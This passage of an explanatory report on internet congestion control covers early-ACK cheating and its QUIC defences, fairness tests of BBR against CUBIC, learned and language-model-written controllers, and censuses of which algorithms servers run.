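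Moncaster and colleagues therefore suggested a milder first test, in which the server sends one packet a few places late. An honest receiver produces duplicate ACKs until the packet arrives. If no duplicates come, the server runs a stricter test, in which it holds a packet back until the receiver reports it missing. A dishonest receiver could wait to see whether the late packet arrives and then produce the duplicates it should have sent. But waiting makes the RTT look longer, which slows the download and cancels the gain from cheating.

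Server operators have their own reason to run such tests, since a client that takes too much leaves less for other clients. Moncaster and colleagues recommended closing the connection of a receiver that fails the stricter test but advised against blocking its address, because many users may share it.

### The same weakness in QUIC

QUIC, a newer protocol that is replacing TCP on the web, makes this kind of test much less disruptive. TCP numbers bytes, so a gap in the numbers means that data is missing, but QUIC numbers packets and never reuses a number, even when it resends data. A server can therefore send packets 1, 2, 3 and 5 without holding any data back, and any client that acknowledges packet 4 is misreporting what it received.

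QUIC's designers knew about early ACKs but disagreed about how much protection to require. In the online IETF discussion *Are random packet number skips still relevant for opportunistic ACK protection?* (2018), one participant asked whether this would not be a "symmetric attack", presumably meaning that it would burden the attacker as much as the victim. Another answered that a client that acknowledges everything hides every loss, so the server keeps speeding up and floods the network. The amplification that Sherwood and colleagues measured also suggests that the burden is far from equal. In IETF's *missing description of what happens when receiving an ACK* (2019), a contributor argued that servers should always treat an ACK for an unsent packet as hostile, calling this "the only defence" against early ACKs.

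The final QUIC standard, published in 2021, says that a server "MAY" skip packet numbers, which in IETF documents means that skipping them is optional. Navarre and Bonaventure (2025), in *MAY is not enough! QUIC servers SHOULD skip packet numbers*, tested 16 server implementations and found that 11 did not skip packet numbers, including those from Meta, Microsoft, Alibaba and Mozilla. Three of the 11, including Cloudflare's quiche, also accepted ACKs for packets they had never sent, so an attacker can exploit them without guessing what they have sent so far.

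Navarre and Bonaventure then wrote a client that acknowledged packets before they arrived, getting slightly further ahead with each new packet it received. They connected it to each of the 11 servers over a link of 5 megabits per second. Every server exceeded the link's capacity, some by a factor of more than 200. Microsoft's server reached 1.5 gigabits per second, 300 times the capacity, but closed the connection after about two seconds because the client had acknowledged an unsent packet. Alibaba's server kept sending at over 100 megabits per second for about 50 seconds.

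The attack also worked outside the laboratory. A large content delivery network agreed to a cautious test against one of its working servers. Navarre and Bonaventure limited their own link to 1 megabit per second, and the server sent up to 100 megabits per second.

The result depended on the congestion control algorithm. BBR sometimes slows down to measure the path, even when it has detected no losses. With one server, this made the client guess wrong, and the server closed the connection. But quiche, which did not check for ACKs of unsent packets, sent more than twice as fast with BBR as with CUBIC, because the early ACKs made the RTT look shorter.

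Cloudflare, which runs quiche on its own network, learned of the two weaknesses on April 10, 2025, and finished patching the network on May 16, according to its *Defending QUIC from acknowledgement-based DDoS attacks* (2025). It found no evidence that anyone had exploited them. NIST's *CVE-2025-4820 Detail* (2025), the entry for early ACKs in the US government's vulnerability database, lists quiche 0.24.4 as the first version with the fix. The entry classifies the flaw as a failure to limit or throttle the use of resources, although quiche did have a throttle, which relied on what the client reported.

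Cloudflare says that the second weakness, accepting ACKs for unsent packets, was not a major problem in itself, because quiche ignored the part of each ACK that covered those packets, but that it made early ACKs easier to exploit. The security company Tenable rates the same flaw as high in severity in its entry, *CVE-2025-4821*.

A server that skips packet numbers also has to decide how often to do so. Navarre and Bonaventure wrote a patch for quiche that skipped at most one number in every 131,072 packets. In their test, the server took 17 seconds to catch the client, and its rate peaked at 18 megabits per second. Cloudflare's own fix skips a number after a random gap that grows with the size of the window. With a window of 100 packets, the gap is roughly 70 to 220 packets. This fix checks fast connections, which can do the most harm, much sooner than the other patch does.

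The developers of Go's *quic* library, one of the 11, made a similar change by adding number skipping, which they described as the standard defence. In July 2025, Navarre and Bonaventure asked the IETF's QUIC working group to change "MAY" to "SHOULD", which would make skipping a recommendation that implementers need a good reason to ignore.

### Whether receivers cheat in practice

The experiments prove that receivers can cheat, but they don't show how common cheating is. In 2014, Moncaster and colleagues wrote that there was no evidence of any TCP implementation exploiting these weaknesses, and that this might be because no test for it was widely available.

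That caution still seems justified. A server can catch a dishonest receiver by holding back packets or skipping packet numbers, but most of the QUIC implementations in the 2025 test did neither. Network operators cannot detect the false ACKs because QUIC encrypts them. Traffic volume does not reveal a dishonest client either. In a test by Navarre and Bonaventure, the dishonest client sent less than an honest one, which had to report all the gaps. Cloudflare found no exploitation, which is reassuring, but the company does not explain how it looked, and before the patch its servers lacked the check that detects false ACKs.

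Technical obstacles may also have discouraged cheating. TCP is normally part of the operating system, so an ordinary program cannot change its ACKs. *Off-Path Attacking the Web* (2012) notes that the attack described by Sherwood and colleagues needs malicious client software that can send raw packets, and that some servers limit the damage by capping each connection. QUIC makes ACKs easier to change because it usually runs inside the application. Navarre and Bonaventure built their client from quiche, which anyone can download and modify.

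Selfish users may have had little to gain from lying. A receiver cannot download faster than its own line allows, however fast the server sends. In the QUIC tests, the client's link still carried only 5 megabits per second, so the extra traffic harmed the network without speeding up the download. Lying helps most when the receiver shares a bottleneck with other people, or early in a transfer, when the window is still small. Opening several connections brings similar benefits without losing data or altering any networking software. Moncaster and colleagues worried that download accelerators, which mostly used parallel connections, would switch to early ACKs, and that their users would not realise they were harming anyone.

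Sherwood and colleagues thought that receivers who want their data usually have a reason to be honest, because false reports tend to make downloads worse. This is true of careless early ACKs but not of split or repeated ACKs, which lose no data. A careful receiver can also profit from early ACKs, as the halved download time in the 1999 experiment shows.

None of this rules out occasional cheating, but large-scale cheating by a popular operating system or browser would probably have come to light. Anyone can record the traffic on their own computer and check whether the computer acknowledges packets before they arrive. A US government security team also warned 80 vendors about early ACKs in 2005. A few people running modified software would be much harder to notice, especially if they chose servers that do not test their clients.

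## Experiments with aggressive senders on a shared link

A server's operator can take more than a fair share of a link by installing a more aggressive algorithm or opening more connections, whereas a receiver has to mislead the server to do so. To measure the effect, researchers send competing flows through a link whose speed and queue they control. Many of these experiments test Google's BBR against CUBIC, the default in the main operating systems.

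### How CUBIC and BBR choose their rates

After a loss, CUBIC cuts its window by 30%. The window then follows a curve that depends on the time since the loss:

window = *M* + 0.4 × (*t* − *K*)³

Here *M* is the window just before the loss, in packets, and *t* is the number of seconds since then. *K*, the cube root of 0.75*M*, is the number of seconds the window takes to return to *M*. If *M* is 100, *K* is 4.2 seconds. The window restarts at 70, climbs to 96 within two seconds and levels off near 100. If there is no further loss, growth then speeds up again, and the window reaches 102 after six seconds and 122 after eight.

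BBRv1, the first version of BBR, relies on two measurements. *Model-Based Insights on the Performance, Fairness, and Stability of BBR* (Scherrer, Legner and colleagues, 2022) describes them as the highest rate at which the network has recently delivered the flow's data and the lowest recent RTT. Their product is the amount of data the path holds when there is no queue. For a path of 100 megabits per second with an RTT of 40 milliseconds, that is 500 kilobytes.

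A BBRv1 sender mostly transmits at its estimated bandwidth. In one of every eight round trips it sends 25% faster to test whether more data gets through, and in the next it sends 25% slower to drain any queue it has built up. If it has measured no lower RTT for ten seconds, it keeps only four packets in the network for 200 milliseconds to let the queue empty and measure the RTT again. It also caps the amount of data it has in the network at twice the path's capacity.

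Neither of BBR's measurements depends on packet loss, which helps on links that drop packets at random. *BBR Fairness Evaluation Using NS-3* (Tang, 2024) simulated single BBR and CUBIC flows on a link of 10 megabits per second. When the link dropped one packet in 10,000, both algorithms got about 9.2 megabits per second. At one in 1,000, BBR still got 9.1, but CUBIC fell to 3.9 because it responds to random losses as if they were congestion. At one in 100, both got only about 1 megabit per second, although Google's tests had found BBR almost unaffected at that level.

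Ignoring loss does more harm when the losses come from a full queue. Suppose a BBRv1 flow and a CUBIC flow each send 50 megabits per second into a 100-megabit-per-second link whose short queue is already full. When BBR tests a rate of 62.5 megabits per second, the total rises to 112.5 and the router drops a ninth of the packets. BBR gets 62.5/112.5 of the link, or 55.6 megabits per second, and raises its bandwidth estimate to match. CUBIC reacts to its losses by cutting its window, which leaves BBR more room at its next test.

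### One BBR flow against sixteen

When the queue is long, BBRv1 usually reaches its cap before the queue overflows. The cap, which its designers meant only as a safeguard, then determines how fast the flow can send. Philip and colleagues describe a test that Google reported to the IETF, in which one BBR flow shared a link with one CUBIC flow. BBR took 40% of the link and left 60% to CUBIC, so it looked more than fair. Other researchers then repeated the test with sixteen CUBIC flows. The BBR flow still took 40%, and each CUBIC flow got less than 4%, compared with an equal share of about 6%.

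*BBR's Sharing Behavior with CUBIC and Reno* (Sarpkaya, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) discusses a model by Ware and colleagues that explains this result. BBRv1's cap depends on its bandwidth and RTT measurements, which don't indicate how many other flows are competing. In the model, BBR's share therefore depends on the queue size and the number of BBR flows, but not on the number of CUBIC flows. Google's test could not have revealed the problem because it included only one competing flow.

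A different problem appears when many BBRv1 flows meet at a short queue. Scherrer, Legner and colleagues worked out where their rates settle. Suppose *N* flows share a link of capacity *c* and each sends at rate *x*:

1. When one flow tests a rate of 1.25*x*, the total becomes (*N* + 0.25)*x*.
2. That flow's part of the link's output is then 1.25*c*/(*N* + 0.25).
3. The flow adopts this as its new estimate, so its rate stops changing only when the result equals *x*.

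This gives *x* = 5*c*/(4*N* + 1). On a link of 100 megabits per second, the rates are:

| BBRv1 flows | Each flow sends | All flows send | Packets lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0% |
| 2 | 55.6 | 111 | 10% |
| 5 | 23.8 | 119 | 16% |
| 10 | 12.2 | 122 | 18% |
| 100 | 1.2 | 125 | 19.8% |

The loss rate approaches 20% as the number of flows grows. Each BBR flow still gets an equal part of the link and only has to resend what the router drops, but a Reno flow with an RTT of 50 milliseconds would get at most about 0.7 megabits per second at a loss rate of 18%, according to the throughput formula. In experiments with ten flows on a 100-megabit link, Scherrer and colleagues measured losses of up to 20% with BBRv1 and around 1% with Reno, CUBIC or BBRv2. They found that when the queue was short, BBRv1 nearly starved flows that slow down after a loss.

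### What versions 2 and 3 changed

Earlier studies had found that BBRv1 could be unfair and cause heavy losses, and Google responded with BBRv2 in 2019. If more than 2% of packets are lost while BBRv2 is testing a higher rate, it stops the test and lowers its long-term limit on how much data it keeps in the network by 30%. It also tests less often than BBRv1, typically every two or three seconds, and between tests it stays 15% below that limit to leave room for other flows.

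BBRv2 also ended the swings between BBR and CUBIC that made the average shares hard to predict. Scherrer and colleagues traced these swings to the pause every ten seconds in which BBRv1 measures the RTT. CUBIC does not pause, so if its window is large, the queue never empties and BBRv1 overestimates the RTT, in one test by 34%. BBRv1 then raises its cap and takes bandwidth from CUBIC, which keeps CUBIC's window small. At the next pause the queue empties, so BBRv1 measures the true RTT and lowers its cap, and CUBIC recovers. BBRv2's sending rate depends less on this measurement.

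The changes made BBRv2 too cautious in many networks, so Google released BBRv3 in 2023. It is mostly the same as BBRv2 but tests for spare bandwidth more aggressively. Sarpkaya, Srivastava and colleagues compared all three versions on a national test network, using transfers of 1,000 seconds and queues that could hold between 1 and 64 times as much data as the path. When BBR flows shared a link with a single CUBIC flow, they got the following:

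| Version | Short queue | Long queue |
|---|---|---|
| BBRv1 | More than a fair share | Less than a fair share |
| BBRv2 | Less than a fair share | Less than a fair share |
| BBRv3 | About a fair share | Less than a fair share |

With long queues, BBRv2 and BBRv3 did better against Reno than against CUBIC, which is more aggressive. When five BBR flows competed with five Reno or CUBIC flows, BBRv3 shared the link slightly less equally than BBRv2 but more equally than BBRv1.

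Other experiments are less favourable to BBRv3. In the 2025 tests by Scherrer and colleagues, it took more than its share from CUBIC and was about as unfair as BBRv1, though without the swings. Zeynali and colleagues (2024) had also found it less fair than BBRv1 when the queue was no larger than the path's capacity. Sarpkaya and colleagues suggest that their results differ from Zeynali's because of the RTT, which was 100 milliseconds in Zeynali's experiment and 30 or 40 in theirs. CUBIC needs longer to regain its window on a long path, and BBRv3 can take more of the link in the meantime. The RTT cannot be the whole explanation, because Scherrer and colleagues found BBRv3 unfair at 40 milliseconds. They used ten flows, a queue 1.5 times the path's capacity and runs of only two minutes, and any of these might also matter.

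The load on the sending computer can also change the result. *2BRobust* (2026) describes a patch that helps BBRv3 when a virtual machine is short of processor time. With the patch, CUBIC still took 60% to 75% of a 100-megabit link when both senders were short of processor time.

On this evidence, BBRv1 could seriously harm competing traffic, and BBRv2 corrected most of that harm, sometimes by losing throughput itself. Whether BBRv3 is fair to CUBIC depends on the path. In Tang's simulations of an early BBR design, the size of the queue alone strongly affected the outcome. BBR dominated when the queue was up to 1.5 times the path's capacity, the two alternated at 3 times, and CUBIC took almost all the bandwidth at 6 times. A sender usually doesn't know the size of the queue, so an operator who switches to BBR cannot be sure of gaining by it.

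### Live services in pairs

Laboratory flows usually send as much as they can throughout a test, unlike real services such as video players, which fetch a few seconds of video at a time and switch to a lower quality when the connection slows. In *Prudentia*, Philip, Athapathu and colleagues (2024) therefore tested services as people use them. Their testbed of the same name, at Carnegie Mellon University, opens two live services at once and makes them share a link.

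The services included the video services YouTube, Netflix and Vimeo, the file services Dropbox, Google Drive, OneDrive and Mega, two video-calling services and three websites. For comparison, the testbed also ran plain transfers with NewReno, CUBIC and BBR. Each service ran in a real browser on a desktop computer with a 4K monitor, because video players pick a lower quality on weaker machines. The shared link carried either 8 or 50 megabits per second, and its FIFO queue could hold about four times as much data as the path itself. Philip, Athapathu and colleagues added delay so that every service had an RTT of 50 milliseconds, which removed TCP's usual bias towards nearby servers.

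Each pair ran in at least ten trials of ten minutes each, and up to thirty if the results varied. The results exclude the first and last two minutes of each trial, as well as any trial with noticeable packet loss elsewhere on the Internet. Most of the published results come from the summer of 2023.

A service's score is the percentage of its max-min fair share that it obtained. Two file downloads sharing the 50-megabit link each have a fair share of 25 megabits. YouTube can use at most 13 megabits, so a download competing with it has a fair share of 37.

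On average, the losing service in a pair got 72% of its fair share. The median was 84%, so a minority of very bad results pulled the average down. The shortfall was worse on the slow link, where 22% of losing services got half their fair share or less. When two copies of the same service competed, the losing copy got 88% of its fair share on average.

Mega reduced its rivals' throughput the most. On the 50-megabit link, they averaged 63% of their fair share, and OneDrive got only 16%, or about 4 megabits per second. YouTube's rivals averaged 117% of their fair share on the 8-megabit link, because YouTube used less than its own. Both services run versions of BBR. Philip, Athapathu and colleagues had confirmed with contacts at Google that YouTube was still using a form of BBRv1, the algorithm that took 40% of a link shared with sixteen CUBIC flows, yet YouTube was one of the least aggressive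 services in the study. They attribute this mainly to its player, which prioritizes a steady picture and can choose only among a few fixed quality levels.

Competing downloads also slowed page loads and delayed video calls. On the slow link, YouTube's home page took 8 seconds to load by itself and 21 seconds with a Mega download running. When video calls competed with NewReno, CUBIC or Mega, between 40% and 90% of their packets exceeded the recommended round-trip limit of 190 milliseconds. NewReno and CUBIC follow the IETF's rules, so even a compliant download can spoil someone else's call.

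These percentages describe what happens when two services compete on a full link, and Philip, Athapathu and colleagues warn against reading them as statistics for the whole Internet. Their testbed forces the services to compete every time, whereas in a home one service may finish before the other starts, or the link may be fast enough for both. The testbed also leaves out wireless links, differences in RTT and competition among more than two services. The test with sixteen CUBIC flows shows that a service can look fair against one rival but unfair against many.

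### The measured effect of parallel connections

Mega downloads a file over five connections at once. In the connection game, this alone would give it five sixths of a link against a rival with one connection, and the rival would get a third of its fair share. To check whether the number of connections explained the damage, Philip, Athapathu and colleagues replaced Mega with five plain BBR flows on the 50-megabit link:

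| Rival with one connection | Fair share obtained against five BBR flows | Fair share obtained against Mega |
|---|---|---|
| Dropbox, which uses BBR | 33% | Almost 90% |
| NewReno and CUBIC transfers | 80–90% | 22–27% |

Against five BBR flows, Dropbox, which also uses BBR, got exactly the share of the link that the connection game predicts. NewReno and CUBIC did much better against those flows, which fits the model by Mishra and colleagues, where a group of BBR flows takes roughly half the link regardless of the group's size. Against Mega, however, Dropbox did better than NewReno and CUBIC.

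The likely reason is the way Mega schedules its downloads. It fetches five pieces of a file at a time, one per connection, and waits until all five have arrived before requesting the next five, so its traffic comes in bursts. Each burst overflows the queue. NewReno and CUBIC then cut their windows and have not recovered when the next burst arrives. Dropbox's BBR flow speeds up quickly enough to use the gaps between bursts.

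Much of the bandwidth that NewReno and CUBIC lost went unused. When they or OneDrive competed with Mega, less than 85% of the link was in use. When the queue was twice as long, Mega's bursts fitted into it, and NewReno and CUBIC got more than 90% of their fair shares. Mega's design therefore harmed other senders without being efficient at taking their bandwidth.

Netflix used up to four connections, all running NewReno. On the 8 Mbps link, it left a competing NewReno transfer with 16% of its fair share and a CUBIC transfer with 20%. On the 50 Mbps link, it did hardly any harm to competing transfers, because its video never needs more than about 8 Mbps. Vimeo used two BBR connections and was not generally unfair on either link. Opening more connections can take bandwidth from others, as game theory predicts, but only if the service has enough data to send.

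### Why an unfair result does not prove intent

Many of the bad results occurred only between particular pairs of services. Mega took most of NewReno's share on the fast link, and NewReno took much of Vimeo's, but Vimeo got its full share against Mega. Microsoft Teams reduced Vimeo to 2.5 Mbps on an 8 Mbps link, even though Teams uses at most 2.6 Mbps. A faster link did not always help. YouTube's speed against Dropbox fell when the link went from 30 to 50 Mbps.

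Software updates changed the results too. Between 2022 and 2023, YouTube's throughput against a plain BBR flow rose by 172% and Google Drive's by 46%. Google's engineers confirmed that these increases coincided with adjustments to YouTube's QUIC software and Google Drive's switch to BBRv3. Two Linux releases also produced different shares, although both nominally contained BBRv1.

An operator could hardly have predicted these results from its choice of algorithm. Philip, Athapathu and colleagues report that most of the operators they contacted were surprised by how their own service affected others. Many already tested their algorithms for fairness, but not the complete service. A service can also do poorly because it slows down more readily than it needs to.

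The surprise is believable, but it is weak evidence of innocence, since an operator that had done it on purpose would also have reason to act surprised. Philip and colleagues treat accident as a working assumption and point out that companies reward engineers for making their own services faster, not for being considerate to competitors. A company can therefore end up with an aggressive service without anyone deciding to cheat, because nobody checks its effect on other traffic.

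An operator's response after learning of the problem is better evidence of its intentions. In their paper on congestion audits, Philip and colleagues credit Google with patching BBR quickly and paying for research into its effects. Mega had not fixed its service when they wrote, even though engineers have long known about the effect of parallel connections. Philip and colleagues propose a standard set of tests that companies could run before releasing a service. Passing would not prove that a service is always fair, but a company that refused to run the tests, or ignored the results, would find it harder to claim that any unfairness was accidental.

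### Controllers that a machine designs

In some newer systems, software works out the sending rule by trying to maximise a score. What the score includes partly determines whether the rule leaves room for other flows.

Aurora, which Jay and colleagues introduced in 2019, is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, so it learns by trial and error which actions earn the highest score. The score rises with throughput and falls with delay and packet loss. According to *Fair-Aurora* (2026), Aurora used 93% of a link whose capacity kept changing, almost 30 percentage points more than CUBIC. The penalties for delay and loss encourage some restraint, but only when congestion affects Aurora's own traffic. The score doesn't include what other flows get, and *Fair-Aurora* compares several ways of adding fairness.

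Other designers have included fairness from the start. *Learning-Based vs Human-Derived Congestion Control* (2025) tested several learned controllers, including Sage, Astraea and Orca, alongside CUBIC and BBRv3. Sage's score depends partly on how friendly it is to CUBIC. Two Astraea flows kept their windows within about 50 packets of each other. Orca, which adjusts CUBIC's window from time to time, generally divided bandwidth more equally than plain CUBIC between flows with different RTTs when the queue was very short.

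These learned controllers were not especially aggressive. Astraea and Vivace, which learns while running, yielded bandwidth to CUBIC, while the human-designed BBRv3 dominated CUBIC when the queue was short. Vegas, the delay-based algorithm from 1994, shared bandwidth well with other Vegas flows but got little against Reno, and Philip and colleagues say engineers abandoned it for this reason. Operators whose competitors run CUBIC or BBR may be equally reluctant to adopt a learned controller that yields to CUBIC.

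One way to use a language model in congestion control is to have it set the congestion window during the transfer. *CCA Reimagined* (2026) takes this approach. The first version left the start of the transfer and the response to losses to NewReno, and a later one gave the model control over more phases. The goal was to balance speed and delay well, and the first question was whether the model could manage a single flow on an unchanging network. That is a sensible start, but it cannot show how the model would behave when another flow competes for the link.

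In *Congestion Control System Optimization with Large Language Models* (2025), He, Gottipati and colleagues asked language models to rewrite BBR's code. Four models from 2024 each produced 3,000 modified versions of the BBR code in MsQuic, Microsoft's QUIC software. Fewer than a third compiled, and the researchers tested those on 408 emulated network conditions based on recordings from home broadband, Starlink, 4G and 5G. They scored each version by its percentage gain in throughput over the original BBR, minus ten times its percentage increase in delay.

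The best version raised throughput by 27% with almost no change in delay. Adjusting BBR's existing settings gained only about 10%. But the tests used one server and one client, with no competing flow on the link, and the score did not include fairness. A version that gained its extra speed by taking bandwidth from CUBIC flows would have scored as well as one that only used idle capacity.

The winning code suggests that the senders did not necessarily become more aggressive. The highest-scoring version, written by Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-72B, cuts its window when packets are lost, and the best one from OpenAI's o1-preview lowers its sending rate as losses rise. Both restored some of the sensitivity to loss that BBRv1 lacked, presumably because a flow alone on a link causes most of its own losses and gains by avoiding them. GPT-4o's best version instead raises BBR's sending rate and window slightly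 whenever it calculates that the flow is using less than the estimated bandwidth, which could make it more aggressive towards other flows. He and colleagues published all these changes for anyone to add to MsQuic, but did not test any of them against a CUBIC flow.

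## What congestion control Internet servers actually run

The effect of these algorithms outside the laboratory depends on which ones servers use. Companies seldom publish this, so researchers download pages from many servers and work out from the packets how each server sets its rate.

### Recognising an algorithm from outside

Outsiders can estimate a server's congestion window, which they cannot read directly, by counting how many packets the server sends before it has to wait for an ACK. The main tools put a slow link in front of the researchers' own computer, so congestion happens where the researchers can control and record it. The tools then compare the server's behaviour with that of known algorithms.

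Mishra, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *The Great Internet TCP Congestion Control Census*, used a tool called Gordon, which measures the window one round trip at a time:

1. Gordon requests a page, withholds all ACKs and counts the packets that arrive before the server starts resending. That number is the first window.
2. It opens a new connection, acknowledges exactly that many packets, stops and counts again. The extra packets make up the second window.
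3. It goes one round trip further with each new connection. It measures every window 15 times and keeps the largest count, because stray losses usually make the count too low.
4. When the window passes 80 packets, it drops one packet. It also switches the link between a higher and a lower speed.

After the dropped packet, a Reno server halves its window and a CUBIC server cuts its window by about 30%. A BBR server does not respond to the drop and keeps its window capped at twice the path's capacity. Gordon's path holds 50 packets at the higher speed and 33 at the lower one, so a BBR server's window moves between about 100 and 67 packets.

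Gordon's hundreds of interrupted connections look like an attack to a website, and by 2023 so many sites blocked it that it could identify the congestion control algorithm of only 4% of those it tried. *Keeping an Eye on Congestion Control in the Wild with Nebby* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2024) therefore introduced Nebby, a tool that drops no packets on purpose and needs only a few downloads. Nebby records traffic near the client and adds delay between the recording point and the client, so that most of the unacknowledged packets have already passed the recording point. With 100 milliseconds of added delay and 20 for the rest of the path, it can observe 83% of the path. It then looks for periodic patterns, such as BBRv1's pause every ten seconds and BBRv2's every five.

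*CCAnalyzer* (Ware, Philip and colleagues, 2024) records the length of the queue at the slow link to identify a server's congestion control algorithm. It takes four 20-second recordings, each with a different link speed or delay, and looks for the closest match among recordings of 15 algorithms. If none is close enough, it labels the server unknown.

All three tools did well on servers where the researchers had chosen the algorithm. Nebby was right 97% of the time and CCAnalyzer every time. Real websites are harder to classify, because they may run an algorithm that is not in any tool's set of known algorithms.

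### What the censuses found

The table gives percentages of all the sites on each list. "Not identified" includes sites that did not respond and sites whose behaviour matched no known algorithm.

| Census | Sites | CUBIC | BBR, any version | Not identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gordon, 2019 | 20,000 | 31% | 19% | 32% |
| Nebby, 2023, from Ohio | 20,000 | 41% | 16% | 18% |
| Nebby, 2023, from São Paulo | 20,000 | 35% | 6% | 38% |
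| CCAnalyzer, 2023 | 10,000 | 4% | 28% | 67% |

Mishra, Sun and colleagues give higher figures for 2019, 36% for CUBIC and 22% for BBR, because they leave out sites that did not respond or had only small pages. BBR was then three years old, and they expected some version of it to overtake CUBIC. They also estimated that BBR already carried more than 40% of Internet traffic, since Sandvine, a network equipment company, attributed 39% to Google's sites alone.

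Four years later, BBR had not overtaken CUBIC in the Nebby census. BBR's share measured from Ohio had fallen from 18% to 15.5%. In Sandvine's 2022 figures, Google accounted for only 14% of traffic, and the large services that Nebby identified as BBR users together accounted for about 21%. The estimate of 40% therefore depended heavily on one company's traffic statistics.

Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues suggest that the stalled growth fits their group's earlier game-theoretic model, in which BBR's advantage shrinks as more sites adopt it. The support is weak, partly because only about half the sites were on both the 2019 and 2023 lists. Among those, 12% had switched from BBR to CUBIC, but the hosting company Cloudflare served three quarters of the sites that switched. It is therefore hard to tell from these figures whether one company made the decision or hundreds of websites each chose based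 on their own throughput.

CCAnalyzer's results suggest the opposite. Ware, Philip and colleagues took their 10,000 sites from a list based on visits by Chrome users and measured them in autumn 2023, during or just after the Nebby measurements. They could not measure 57% of the sites because they did not respond, were too far away or sent too slowly to fill the link. Of the roughly 4,300 others, 66% ran BBR, 8% ran CUBIC and 24% were unknown.

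Different lists cannot explain the whole gap, because the two censuses differ on the same hosting companies. CCAnalyzer labelled 1,595 Cloudflare sites as BBR and six as CUBIC, but Nebby found Cloudflare sites leaving BBR for CUBIC. For Akamai, a large content delivery network, CCAnalyzer found mostly BBR and Nebby found Akamai's own algorithm. One of the tools may be wrong. They could also both be right if servers choose their algorithm to suit the path, since Nebby's link carried 0.2 megabits per second and CCAnalyzer's carried 5 or 10. Akamai told the 2019 researchers that its servers sometimes switch algorithms mid-connection.

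In the newest census, *CClinguist* (Li, Qi and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 7,000 web servers with a tool that learns to recognise algorithms without expert rules, and again found unknown variants. *Evaluation of TCP Congestion Control for Public High-Performance Wide-Area Networks* (2026) still describes CUBIC as the dominant algorithm and BBRv1 as widely deployed.

Website counts are also a poor guide to video, which makes up most Internet traffic. The pauses between a video player's requests hide the pattern that the tools rely on. In *VCCAnalyzer*, Kaneria, Ware and Seshan (2025) found that accuracy on video streams fell to 60% for Nebby and 82% for CCAnalyzer. They restored accuracy to 100% in their tests by choosing link speeds at which the player rarely pauses and smoothing over the remaining gaps. Among popular services they found BBR, CUBIC and one algorithm they could not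 identify.

In Nebby's browser tests, 12 of 17 streaming and calling services used BBR for audio and video, and several used CUBIC for everything else. On Apple TV's website, a CUBIC flow carrying a banner advertisement could slow down the BBR flow carrying the film.

### Departures from common practice

The censuses record which algorithm a server runs, but a sender can also gain by starting faster or by opening more connections.

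Google thought the 2009 standard's initial window of two to four packets was too small for web pages. It tried ten on its own servers and reported in 2010 that responses arrived about 10% sooner on average. Linux made ten its default in 2011. As with CUBIC, the IETF published the change after the software had adopted it, as an experimental standard, RFC 6928, in 2013. Mishra, Sun and colleagues found that by 2019 most connections began with ten packets.

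Akamai went further, and the IETF did not raise its limit to match. In *An Empirical View on Content Provider Fairness*, Rüth, Kunze and Hohlfeld (2019) tested two Akamai addresses and found that one started with 16 packets and the other with 32. A page of 32 packets takes four round trips if the sender starts with four packets, three if it starts with ten, and one if it starts with 32.

Web browsers similarly changed the rule on parallel connections. Around 2008, the main browsers raised their limit from two connections per server to about six, because pages with many small images loaded faster that way. The 2014 revision of the web standard dropped the fixed limit as impractical and only encouraged restraint. HTTP/2, published a year later, removes much of the reason for opening six connections by letting many requests share one. Even so, ten of the 17 services in Nebby's browser tests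 had six connections open at some point, though not necessarily to the same server.

Download managers let the user choose how many connections to open. The free program aria2 opens one connection per server by default but allows up to 16. Large scientific transfers commonly split a file across connections, and *Evaluation of TCP Congestion Control for Public High-Performance Wide-Area Networks* compares one connection with ten for terabyte files. Nobody has standardised or stopped the practice for home downloads.

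Akamai's algorithm is the best-documented private one. In 2019, 1,103 of the 20,000 sites, all of them on Akamai, kept a window of 1.2 to 1.5 times the path's capacity and did not react when Gordon dropped a packet. They still responded to congestion, because they slowed down when the link did. Akamai confirmed that the algorithm was probably FAST TCP, which began as university research and uses delay as its main signal of congestion.

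The 2023 behaviour is harder to defend on those grounds. Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues found Akamai sites sending at a fixed rate for several seconds and then backing off, apparently regardless of losses or the link's capacity. TikTok and some other sites outside Akamai behaved similarly. Akamai has published no specification for this algorithm, so outsiders cannot say how it is supposed to respond when a link fills up. In 2019, Gordon had also recorded the Chinese question-and-answer site Zhihu increasing its window to a very high level and keeping it there whatever happened to the link.

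TCP Brutal openly abandons the rule. Developers of Hysteria, a proxy program for getting around Internet censorship, wrote it for paths where ordinary TCP barely works. Traffic entering China can lose 10% to 50% of its packets at the border. According to the throughput formula, a Reno flow with a round-trip time of 200 milliseconds and a loss rate of 10% gets at most about 0.23 megabits per second. With Brutal, the user sets a speed, and the sender maintains it by sending faster when packets are lost, up to a limit. At a loss rate of 10%, it transmits about 55.6 megabits per second to deliver 50.

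Brutal speeds up when packets are lost, which is the opposite of what Jacobson's rule requires. If many senders on a crowded link did this, they could bring back the congestion collapse of 1986. Users have a reasonable case for it when the losses come from interference at the border, because slowing down would not reduce them. But the sender cannot tell those losses from ones caused by a full queue, and other people sharing the link suffer either way. The IETF has not adopted Brutal, and Brutal's developers still distribute it. The main deterrent may be the risk of detection by the censor, since a flow that speeds up under loss stands out from ordinary traffic.

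### Senders that yield more than they have to

BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which users send each other pieces of files, at first burdened shared links but later adopted a gentler algorithm than the standard requires. Its programs open connections to many users and often upload for hours. Each connection followed TCP's rule, but together they filled the slow upload links of home users. If an upload link carries 1 megabit per second and the modem can queue 250 kilobytes, a full queue delays everything the household sends by two seconds.

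In 2007, customers of Comcast, a US cable company, noticed that their BitTorrent uploads kept breaking off. That October, Associated Press tests showed that Comcast was sending forged TCP messages that made the computers at both ends close the connection. Comcast said it was managing congestion. The Federal Communications Commission ordered the company to stop in August 2008, but a federal court overturned the order in 2010 because the commission had not shown that it had the authority to issue it.

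By then Comcast had replaced the forged messages with a system that treated all programs alike. When part of the network was nearly full, customers who had been using most of their contracted speed for about 15 minutes got lower priority until they slowed down. Comcast enforced this policy itself and applied it to customers rather than flows, much as Briscoe had wanted.

Meanwhile, BitTorrent's developers changed the sending software. They began testing a new transport protocol in µTorrent in late 2008 and turned it on by default in 2010. In 2012, the IETF published the protocol's congestion control method, LEDBAT (Low Extra Delay Background Transport), as an experimental standard, RFC 6817.

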